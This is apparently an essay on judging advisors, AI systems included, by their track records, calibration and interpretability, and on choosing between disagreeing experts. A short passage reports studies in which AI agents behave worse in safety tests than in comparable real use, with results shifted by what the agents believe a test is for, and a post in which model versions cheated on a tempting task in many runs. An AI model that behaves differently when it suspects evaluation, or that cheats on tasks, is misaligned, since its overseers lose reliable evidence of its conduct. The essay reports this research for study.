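Now suppose the monitor reads 100 traces and gets every one right. Its error rate need not be zero. If the true rate is q and the cases are independent, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. By the usual convention, one rules out any q that would make such a run less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for q gives the upper limit

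q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | 3/n | The limit as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% | 1 in 34 |
| 352 | 0.85% | 0.85% | 1 in 118 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.60% | 1 in 167 |

The figure of 352 comes from an example in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how much time AI assistance saves. In that example, checking an AI system's drafts stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85 per cent of them contain an error. To be 95 per cent confident that the system is that good, a user has to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

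A long record without errors helps rule out bad advisors but does little to distinguish between good ones. An advisor who errs 5 per cent of the time would get through 100 cases without a mistake only about once in 170 attempts. One who errs 1 per cent of the time would do so in 37 per cent of attempts, so a clean run of 100 doesn't show that an advisor's error rate is below 1 per cent. A single error among the 100 cases raises the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the error rate from 2.95 to about 4.7 per cent.

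The limit also holds only if whoever scored the cases noticed every error. If they would notice only 80 per cent of errors, the limit has to be divided by 0.8, so 100 apparently clean cases support a limit of 3.7 per cent. The limit also applies only to the same mix of cases. If 95 of the 100 traces came from ordinary patients and 5 from patients with pacemakers, the record for pacemakers is five clean cases, which is consistent with an error rate as high as 45 per cent.

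### Scoring stated confidence

An overall error rate doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. An advisor who says how sure they are of each answer can help, if the stated confidence is informative. One way to score that confidence is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that each answer is right and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

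Imagine three advisors who each answer ten questions and get seven right.

| Advisor | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% on all ten | 0.21 |
| Ben | 95% on all ten | 0.27 |
| Cleo | 90% on six, all of them right; 40% on four, one of them right | 0.09 |

Ben is overconfident and Ana is perfectly calibrated, but neither helps the user find the three mistakes. Cleo does, because a user who accepts her six confident answers and checks the other four will catch all three.

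The squaring is there to reward honesty. Suppose Ana thinks an answer is 70 per cent likely to be right. If she states a probability p, her expected score is

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21,

which is lowest when p is 0.7. Scores with this property are *proper scoring rules*. If her score were the plain difference, without squaring, she would expect 0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p = 0.7 − 0.4p, and would do best by claiming to be certain.

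ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score on 15 AI models released in 2025 and early 2026. They wrote 200 questions with four options each and kept them private. Some needed careful arithmetic, and others asked for things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25 per cent can expect to score 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the guesser, and the worst scored 0.367.

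A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5 per cent right and scored 0.105. The most accurate model got 82.7 per cent right but scored almost the same. One volunteer is a weak human baseline, but the comparison shows that an advisor can make up for knowing less by being better calibrated, that is, clearer about what they don't know.

Other measurements are less encouraging. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering systems from six AI laboratories and found that they routinely claimed 90 to 100 per cent confidence but were right far less often than that. The systems gave 120 of 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100. That figure alone wouldn't prove overconfidence, because a well-calibrated advisor who is usually 90 per cent sure will also make most of their mistakes at that confidence.

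Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked for a harder kind of forecast. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to settle. The model gave each one a probability and then attempted them all over the following weeks. The researchers dropped 13, mostly because somebody had already solved them or the wording was defective. For the other 87, the model's forecasts averaged 61.7 per cent, but it solved 9 (10.3 per cent, with an interval from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent).

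Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50 per cent every time. Saying 10 per cent every time would have scored about 0.09, though choosing that figure takes hindsight. The exclusions don't explain the gap, because the uncorrected count was still only 13 out of 100. Solving nine open conjectures is still remarkable, and the model's forecasts did help to predict which ones it would solve. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given a probability of at least 75 per cent, compared with 5 of the other 70.

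If an advisor's claims of "80 per cent" have come true 40 per cent of the time, a user should read the next one as 40 per cent. Estimating such a correction takes more data than it may seem. The model solved 3 of the 8 conjectures to which it had given between 80 and 89 per cent, and the interval for that share runs from 14 to 69 per cent. One argument settled two linked problems and another settled three, so some of the successes were related and the true uncertainty is wider still.

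### How records mislead

An advisor who takes easy cases looks better than one who takes hard ones. In *Track Records*, Huang mentions a top scientist who is interested only in extremely difficult questions and so has a worse record than lesser colleagues. The effect can be large, as these two imaginary surgeons show.

| | Routine operations that succeeded | Difficult operations that succeeded | All operations |
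|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 882 of 900 (98%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 95% |
| Surgeon B | 198 of 200 (99%) | 640 of 800 (80%) | 84% |

Surgeon B is better at both kinds of operation but has a much worse overall record. A patient should look at the column for the operation they need, though a hospital may not publish it.

Some results never reach the record. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have held back bad results or described them favourably. They may also have chosen more promising drugs to study, so we can't tell from the gap how much is missing.

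An old swindle works only because the victim doesn't see the failed predictions. A tipster writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. Each week after that, the tipster writes only to those who received the correct prediction and splits them the same way. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row, even though the tipster knows nothing about shares.

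Luck can do the same without any dishonesty. Among 100 advisors who each err 3 per cent of the time, about five will get through 100 cases without a mistake, and anyone who looks for a clean record will find one of those five. Huang shows with a simulation that trusting lucky records can hurt a whole community. Each simulated scientist tosses the same biased coin and tries to estimate how often it lands heads. They can all see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far, and most move their estimates towards those of the scientists with the best records.

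On average, these scientists ended up less accurate than scientists who ignored one another. A few lucky ones attracted followers early, and opinions then became so similar that the records could no longer separate good estimates from slightly worse ones. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, it takes roughly 8,000 tosses to distinguish a scientist who believes 70 per cent from one who believes 72. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited 50 tosses before consulting the records. A patient choosing a doctor is in a different position from these simulated experts, who copy each other, but also has reason to distrust a short run of successes.

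An advisor's past results also reflect the conditions that produced them. For AI systems those are often test conditions, and a system may behave differently in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI studied how AI agents respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during long tasks, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use, although one might expect agents to behave better when tested.

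The agents' understanding of the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than knowing that it was a test. Telling them that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the right or the wrong purpose shifted their results substantially in opposite directions. More generally, when AI systems suspect that they are being tested, their results are a weaker guide to how they will behave in use. This problem is part of the background to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

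Developers also replace AI systems every few months, often with a new version under almost the same name. For the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable the same task, which offered a tempting way to cheat. Version 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs and version 5.2 in 34 per cent, but peralice calls these figures, which come from a couple of days' work, very tentative. Performance can also change with a system's settings. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.117 at its standard level of reasoning effort and a worse score of 0.141 at the lowest.

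Users should therefore note the version and settings next to each result in their log. They can also keep a set of scored cases and test each new version on them before relying on it. The cases have to stay private, because a model trained on them may have memorized the answers.

### Uneven accuracy across similar tasks

Even a record from the right version in the right conditions is an average, and the advisor may be much worse on some questions than on others that look similar. Users of AI systems often find that a small change in a question's wording turns a good answer into a confidently wrong one. People call such systems "jagged".

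Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains the problem with a bridge. The pylons are questions whose answers the system knows. Between them it has to fill in, on planks that sag more the longer the span. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so that the average span is 5 metres. Someone who crosses the bridge spends 20 per cent of the walk on short spans and 80 per cent on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

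0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

A user who can tolerate 6 metres would accept this bridge after reading the engineer's average, and would be wrong to.

In the full model, questions lie along a line, with known points scattered at random at an average density of λ per unit of length. The right answer drifts randomly along the line. For a question at distance d from one end of a gap of length X between neighbouring known points, the system's expected squared error is d(X − d)/X, which is zero at the known points and largest in the middle. Over the whole gap it averages X/6. A random question is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one, so the gap it lands in has an average length of 2/λ, although the average length of all gaps is 1/λ. The expected squared error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) expected in a gap of length 1/λ.

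Gans uses the model to explain why surprising failures persist as AI systems improve. Doubling the number of pylons gives spans of 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still spends 80 per cent of the time on the long ones. The explanation holds for relative unevenness, but the bridge has become safer because no span is now longer than 4 metres. A walker who can tolerate spans of 6 metres can cross without worrying.

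The doubling of the error also depends on where the test questions come from, because it arises when a test gives every gap the same weight. If someone draws test questions at random from their own work, the questions will fall in long gaps as often as their later questions will, so the average error rate will be accurate for that work. The model is therefore a good reason not to rely on an error rate from someone else's test, but a weaker reason to distrust averages in general.

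An advisor's average error rate doesn't show which questions it is likely to get wrong. In Gans's model, users who can tell where an advisor is reliable get some value from it even if it is too error-prone to use without that knowledge, because they can rely on it only for those questions. Well-calibrated confidence would be one way to identify them. Another is to keep a separate record for each type of question, but that requires many more cases. Showing that an advisor errs less than 1 per cent of the time overall takes about 300 cases without an error, and showing this separately for ten types of question takes about 3,000.

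## Deciding whether past results are enough when the workings are hidden

A record shows how often an advisor was right, but not how it reached its answers. A repair technician can usually explain a diagnosis, but a neural network, a program that adjusts many numerical weights until its outputs fit past examples, may reach one through millions of calculations that nobody could follow. If such a system has a good record, users have to decide whether that is enough or whether somebody should also understand how it works.

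### Degrees of opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't then know everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result. A heart monitor is opaque to the patient but perhaps not to its designer, and it might stop being opaque to the patient if they studied engineering. Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque to people if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know everything relevant to whether to believe the result.

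Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two obstacles to checking a computation. The computer may produce and discard the steps too fast for people to access them, or people may have access to the steps but not enough time to check them all. Someone who knows a processor's circuits could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but nobody could do this for most scientific simulations.

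An advisor's workings can also be hidden because its owner keeps them secret. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin (2018) says in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the tool's documentation suggests people could understand the formula if the owner published it. A law could require the owner to do so, but publishing the steps of a simulation would not make them understandable in the same way, because there are billions of them, too many for a person to read.

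### The case for relying on results

Durán and Formanek think scientists can be justified in believing the results of an essentially opaque simulation. They start from Goldman's reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If it makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, unlike a bad machine that made one by luck.

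Goldman's theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that researchers who call a simulation reliable should be able to give reasons, which can come from four sources. They call this view *computational reliabilism*.

| Source | What researchers do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the program solves its equations correctly, and compare its results with measurements | The measurements may not cover the intended use |
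| Robustness analysis | Build several different models and see whether they agree | The models may share a mistake |
| History of successes and failures | Reuse techniques that have worked before | A technique may fail in a new field |
| Expert knowledge | Ask specialists whether the assumptions and results are plausible | Specialists may share a prejudice |

Two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak agreed closely. The share of people affected was 5 to 10 per cent higher in the second, which the researchers attributed to its assumption that people mix evenly. The agreement is good evidence that the timing doesn't depend on how a model represents contacts. But the researchers gave both models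 the same starting conditions, so a mistake in those conditions could have shifted both peaks.

Each source of reliability needs its own support, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain ends. In practice, it probably ends with something people can observe, such as the number of patients in hospital.

Some medical ethicists make a similar argument using drugs as examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies moods. Doctors rely on both drugs because they have seen them work. By contrast, some treatments based on plausible theories have done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would keep the cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Many people expected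 high doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one large trial early because participants taking beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more lung cancer and deaths.

These ethicists add that doctors' own judgement is often opaque, even to themselves. They conclude that hospitals should test each AI system on the exact task it will perform and should not prefer a less accurate system merely because people can understand it. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI systems become more accurate and reliable than doctors, doctors will have a prima facie duty to align their verdicts with those of the systems.

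Critics reply that patients benefit from a system only if doctors interpret its answers correctly and patients accept them, so a slightly less accurate system that doctors understand might do more good. This is quite possible, but it is a prediction about doctors and patients that a hospital could test by trying both systems.

### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas for almost a century. The earliest example in Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) is a 1928 study of 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions, but left many cases undecided.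 They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail.

In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and school marks. The counsellors had the same information, plus personality tests and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

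A 1941 study of electroshock treatment predicted outcomes with a 30-item scale that included psychiatrists' impressions of the patient as well as more objective facts. Across all 343 patients, the scale predicted about 81 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 45 per cent for the psychiatric staff. The psychiatrists apparently noticed useful things about patients but were poor at combining them into a prediction.

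In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons of predictions by experts and by statistical methods. With a later correction to one comparison, the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in all of them. Grove and his co-workers then searched for all comparisons in English since the 1920s that concerned health or human behaviour, and found 136 usable studies. They left out studies in which experts could skip hard cases that the statistical method had to predict. In most of the remaining studies the experts had more information than the statistical method, and in none did they have less.

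They counted a method as better only if its lead was at least about as large as 60 per cent right against 50 per cent. By that standard, the formulas won in 64 studies, the experts won in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. The experts' training and experience made little difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 per cent and found them substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the method of analysis. A later review of 67 studies of mental health predictions found a 13 per cent advantage for formulas in its most stringent sample.

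These studies are strong evidence against choosing an advisor on the grounds that it can give reasons. The experts could explain their predictions, but that didn't make the predictions more accurate. The studies don't show that an opaque system is better than one people can read, though, because people could inspect most of the formulas. Anyone could have read Burgess's list and objected to an item on it, while the psychiatrists' reasoning was much harder to examine.

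### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, scoring 0.86 on one dataset, while logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

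Another model consisted of rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The doctors on the project thought this was probably true of the data, because hospitals treated asthma patients with pneumonia as urgent cases and often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

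The network could pass its tests and still be dangerous. Suppose, for example, that 5 in 100 asthma patients die if they get intensive care and 25 in 100 die if they go home.

1. In the past, hospitals gave nearly all of them intensive care, so about 5 in 100 died. Among all pneumonia patients, about 11 in 100 died.
2. A network trained on these records learns that asthma goes with low risk.
3. Researchers test it on other patients from the same records. Hospitals had given these patients the usual care too, so again about 5 in 100 of those with asthma died, and the network scores well.
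4. A hospital now uses the network to decide whom to send home. It sends home the asthma patients, and 25 in 100 of them die.

The test measured patients' risk of death under the care they had received. The hospital needed to know their risk if it sent them home, but the records contained almost no asthma patients who had gone home. A larger test of the same kind would have increased everyone's confidence in the result without measuring the risk of sending these patients home.

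The researchers could have corrected the network's mistake about asthma, but they rejected the network because they didn't know what else it had learned. For example, if hospitals also took special care of pregnant women, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression, which had made the same mistake but let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

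Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They used a model that adds up separate risk scores, most of them for a single feature such as age, and displays each as a graph. It scored 0.857, slightly higher than the less readable methods they tried. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, probably for similar reasons, a pattern nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The graph for heart rate showed that the data had no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

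Defenders of relying on results can accept all of this and reply that the network should be tested on the task it will be used for, since the researchers had tested it on a different one. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, agrees that the asthma rule was not wrong in itself. An insurer estimating how many patients will die under normal care should use it. But someone had to notice that the two tasks differed, and the clue came from a readable model and from doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma.

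### Which cases a reliability figure covers

The pneumonia case is an instance of the *reference class problem*. Every case belongs to many classes, and an advisor's reliability may differ in each. Suppose a heart monitor is right on 95 per cent of all traces, on 92 per cent of those from people over 65, and on 7 of the 10 from people over 65 with a pacemaker. A trace from a 70-year-old with a pacemaker belongs to all three classes.

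The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Here the narrowest class has only ten cases, and the 95 per cent interval for its share of right answers is 40 to 89 per cent. The user has to choose between a precise figure for people who differ from this patient and an imprecise one for people who resemble her. The pacemaker may not even matter more than, say, the patient's weight, for which the clinic may have no separate figures.

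This is a serious problem for computational reliabilism, which assumes that a process reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one. The pneumonia patients in the test resembled future patients in every feature the researchers had recorded. They differed in what the hospital would do with the prediction, which the data did not record.

Knowing how an advisor works can help identify the right class of past cases to judge it by. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appears on images from portable machines. Hospitals often use these machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the word can help predict illness without revealing anything about the lungs. Someone who knows this will expect the network's accuracy to change at a hospital that uses its machines differently, and will collect a separate record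 there.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on *interpretable* models, which people can understand directly. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests, Rudin says these models are often not significantly less accurate than others, contrary to the usual objection. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different methods differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Much larger gains came from understanding the results and then correcting the data.

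COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with three rules that a computer found in data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. The rules and COMPAS made similar proportions of each kind of error. Data-entry errors are also less likely with the rules. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, the chance of at least one error among COMPAS's 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. A judge can see at once that the rules ignore how serious the present crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

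Rudin distrusts explanations that a second model produces for an opaque one. If the second model always matched the first, people could use it instead. If it matches only 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. The second model may also give the same answers as the first for different reasons. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

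Rudin proposes a rule against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. The medical ethicists object to giving up accuracy, which the rule doesn't require, so the dispute is mainly about how often an equally good interpretable model exists. Rudin expects one in many fields, because a limited amount of data usually fits many models about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. The later pneumonia model supports this, since a better method removed the loss of accuracy that interpretability seemed to require in the 1990s. But most of Rudin's examples involve tables of meaningful features. Nobody has a short list of rules that could write a legal memo, so the proposed rule would allow an opaque system for that.

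### Koskinen's case for accountable experts

Koskinen grants that Durán and Formanek describe scientific practice well, but objects that they leave out responsibility. Koskinen argues that nobody can be held accountable for how an opaque system works, an objection that would still apply if such systems were very accurate. With an ordinary instrument, somebody can answer for how it works and for the value judgements in its design, such as which kind of error matters more.

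One of Koskinen's examples is a small printed patch of jumbled colours. When researchers placed it in a scene, image-recognition systems classified the scene as a toaster, whatever else was there and even when the lighting and camera angle changed. It was not entirely clear why the patch worked. Developers can now test for it, but they would have had little reason to do so beforehand.

Human minds are opaque too, but Koskinen argues that scientists judge a colleague's claim by its public justification, which others can examine. An opaque system's output may have no such justification. This argument is good when the output is itself the evidence, as when a system classifies thousands of images for a study. It doesn't apply to a proof that a computer can check, and Koskinen accepts that opacity is harmless when a system only suggests a hypothesis that scientists then justify by other means.

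Testing is also worth more than the answer implies. A published test is a kind of public justification, because others can examine the cases and repeat the measurements, and the testers can answer for the error rate they report. The error rate may be all anyone needs for a count of galaxies, but a defendant in court has a stronger claim to know the reasons for their own result.

### What inspection adds to a record

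Reading a model doesn't show how often it is right. Even someone who found every graph in the pneumonia model sensible would need test results to know that. Inspection is more useful for finding cases that past results don't cover, and it requires knowledge of the subject as well as a readable model. A reader who didn't know how hospitals treat patients with asthma might have taken the rule for a medical discovery.

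The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because the pneumonia researchers had only records of patients whose care doctors had chosen. A randomised trial assigns a drug by chance, so it measures what happens when doctors prescribe it. A comparable trial of the model would send some patients home on its advice and let doctors decide about the rest. The medical ethicists call for such trials.

Even a trial can miss a danger to a small group. Suppose it has 1,000 patients on each side, including 30 with asthma. With the invented death rates above, sending those 30 home would cause about six extra deaths. About 110 patients would die on each side anyway, and chance alone could easily make the two totals differ by 14. If using the model also saved a few other patients, the total would not show the harm at all. But a doctor who read the rule about asthma could have predicted the harm before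 anyone was sent home.

A track record can therefore be enough when an advisor keeps doing the same task for the same kind of people and its answers don't change the conditions that made it accurate. If a hospital starts using an old prediction to decide who gets treatment, it needs a new trial, and preferably a model that its doctors can read. The woman deciding about a blood thinner could rely on the results of randomised trials if they included enough people like her, even if nobody knew how the drug worked.

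## Choosing between experts without a record to go on

Suppose the patient with atrial fibrillation sees a second cardiologist, who advises against the blood thinner, and she has no record of either doctor's past advice. Goldman calls this the *novice/2-expert problem*. He asks whether a layperson can, without becoming an expert, have good reason to trust one of two rival experts more than the other. Scientists often judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own, but the patient has no opinions about heart rhythms that she would trust enough to do this.

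The best evidence would be a track record. Goldman lists four other sources of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each of them, their credentials, and their interests. Each can help, but can also mislead her if somebody deliberately fakes it.

### Judging an argument one can't follow

The patient can ask both doctors for their reasons. Some of their statements will be *esoteric*, Goldman's word for statements whose truth a layperson can't judge from personal knowledge, such as a remark about the shape of the waves on her trace. Others will be *exoteric*, meaning she can judge them. If the second doctor says the patient fell twice last winter, she knows whether that is true.

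If she could judge all the premises and how well they support the conclusion, she would have what Goldman calls *direct argumentative justification*, but she will rarely have it. Even if she accepts that she fell twice, she can't tell how much this raises the risk of bleeding, and the doctors may disagree about exactly that.

*Indirect argumentative justification* comes from how the experts argue. Suppose the first doctor answers every objection the second raises, but the second does not answer the first's. The patient can't tell whether the answers are correct, but she may infer that the first doctor probably knows more about the subject and so is more likely to be right. Goldman warns against giving much weight to how quick and polished the answers are, since a well-coached witness can also answer that way.

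Others think this concedes too little. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, doubts that skill in argument is much evidence of expertise, because a quack may argue as well as a competent doctor. A patient would need medical training to pick out the good objections and count only those. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

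These objections mostly concern people who argue well, and a listener may learn more from someone who argues badly. Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, imagines someone who denies that there are any fossils of animals between one species and another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier simply repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that this is no reply, though this test won't catch a denier who makes up a reply.

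### Debate before a weaker judge

Experiments with AI systems can show whether debate helps a judge who knows less than the debaters, because the experimenters know the right answer and can keep it from the judge. The idea began with *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), in which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI by training two systems to argue for different answers and rewarding the one that convinces a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, since the honest debater can point the judge to the one step that is wrong.

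The first judge was a small program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89 per cent of the time when two debaters, one of them defending a wrong digit, took turns choosing them.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates in ordinary language. Human judges answered questions about a story that only the AI debaters had read, and were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for judges who had no help. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The judges therefore had some direct evidence, in Goldman's sense, as well as an impression of who argued better.

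Salman Rahman and colleagues studied a harder subject, Covid-19, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). People with either mainstream or sceptical views about the disease judged factual claims about it after hearing from two opposed AI advisors or from a single one. Debate improved accuracy by about 10 per cent overall compared with a single advisor. The gain was about 15 per cent for people with mainstream views but 5 per cent for sceptics, who most needed correcting.

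Debate may also help less as the debaters become more capable relative to their supervisor. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), using four games in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten times as many points as the weaker. At that gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52 per cent of the time in debate and at most 14 per cent of the time in the other three games.

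A dishonest debater can also make an argument too long to refute. If a calculation has 1,000 steps and one error, the honest debater may know that the result is wrong but be unable to find the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed that one debater break the problem into parts and the other only estimate how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win under these rules, but only for arguments that still hold when the estimates are slightly off.

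The patient can ask each doctor to respond to the other's letter and to cite something she can look up, such as a page of a treatment guideline. Her position would then be a little closer to that of the judges who could see which quotations were genuine.

### Counting the experts who agree

She could also ask more cardiologists. If eight out of ten recommend the drug, siding with them seems reasonable, though Goldman uses probability theory to show when this is a mistake.

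Let H be the claim that the drug is right for her, and let X(H) mean that the first doctor, X, believes it. The strength of X's opinion as evidence is the *likelihood ratio*

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H),

which is the chance that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the chance that X would believe it if it were false. If these chances are 80 and 20 per cent, the ratio is 4. Say the patient starts out thinking H as likely as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

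Now a second doctor, Y, agrees with X. The ratio for both opinions together is

[P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H)].

The first factor is still 4. The second depends on whether Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

| Second doctor | Agrees if X is right | Agrees if X is wrong | Second factor | Probability of H after both |
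|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower of X | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Usually follows X, whether X is right or wrong | 80% | 80% | 1 | 80% |
| Partly independent | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Fully independent, as good as X | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

Goldman calls a doctor like those in the first two rows a *non-discriminating reflector*. A thousand of them would leave the probability at 80 per cent, so a minority can outweigh a majority. Suppose two independent doctors recommend the drug and five oppose it, but four of the five just repeat what the fifth told them. If each independent opinion has the same strength, the odds are 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 4 to 1 in favour of the drug.

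A second doctor can be independent of the first in the relevant way even if the two have been in contact. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second doctor may use separate evidence, for instance by recording a new heart trace. Or the second doctor may start from the first doctor's reasons but look for flaws in them, and would have disagreed if there had been a serious one. The patient can encourage the first kind of independence by not telling the second doctor what the first one advised.

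The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume that experts are independent unless they have reason to doubt it. Goldman disagreed, because experts in the same field have often learned from the same teachers and colleagues. This seems right, and it means experts can be dependent without ever having met.

Barnett concludes in *Belief Dependence* that a second opinion adds nothing if one could have predicted it with certainty from the first. In a deliberately unrealistic example, millions of people tell a chicken's sex by its strut, and one woman tells it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If the millions say a chicken is male and the woman says it is female, the chicken is equally likely to be either, even though none of the millions copied anyone.

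All of this can be hard to apply to a whole science. Levy points out that scientists have to depend on one another, and that how much they should do so differs from field to field. A biologist can reasonably accept the theory of evolution partly on trust. Opponents of a scientific consensus can always call it groupthink, and laypeople can't easily tell when the charge is fair.

### Followers who choose their leader well

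*When experts disagree* (Coady, 2007) argues that Goldman's principle about followers is not true in general, because someone who repeats an expert's opinion may have chosen that expert for good reasons. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese survey of the debate by Alves and Posselt, gives Coady's example of people who rely on a particular weather forecaster because they know the forecaster's record. These people may be poor at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, an ability called *meta-expertise*. Their agreement should make a newcomer more confident in the forecast.

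Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive and applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists had accepted the conclusions of a few colleagues without redoing the work, they would know better than outsiders which colleagues to believe.

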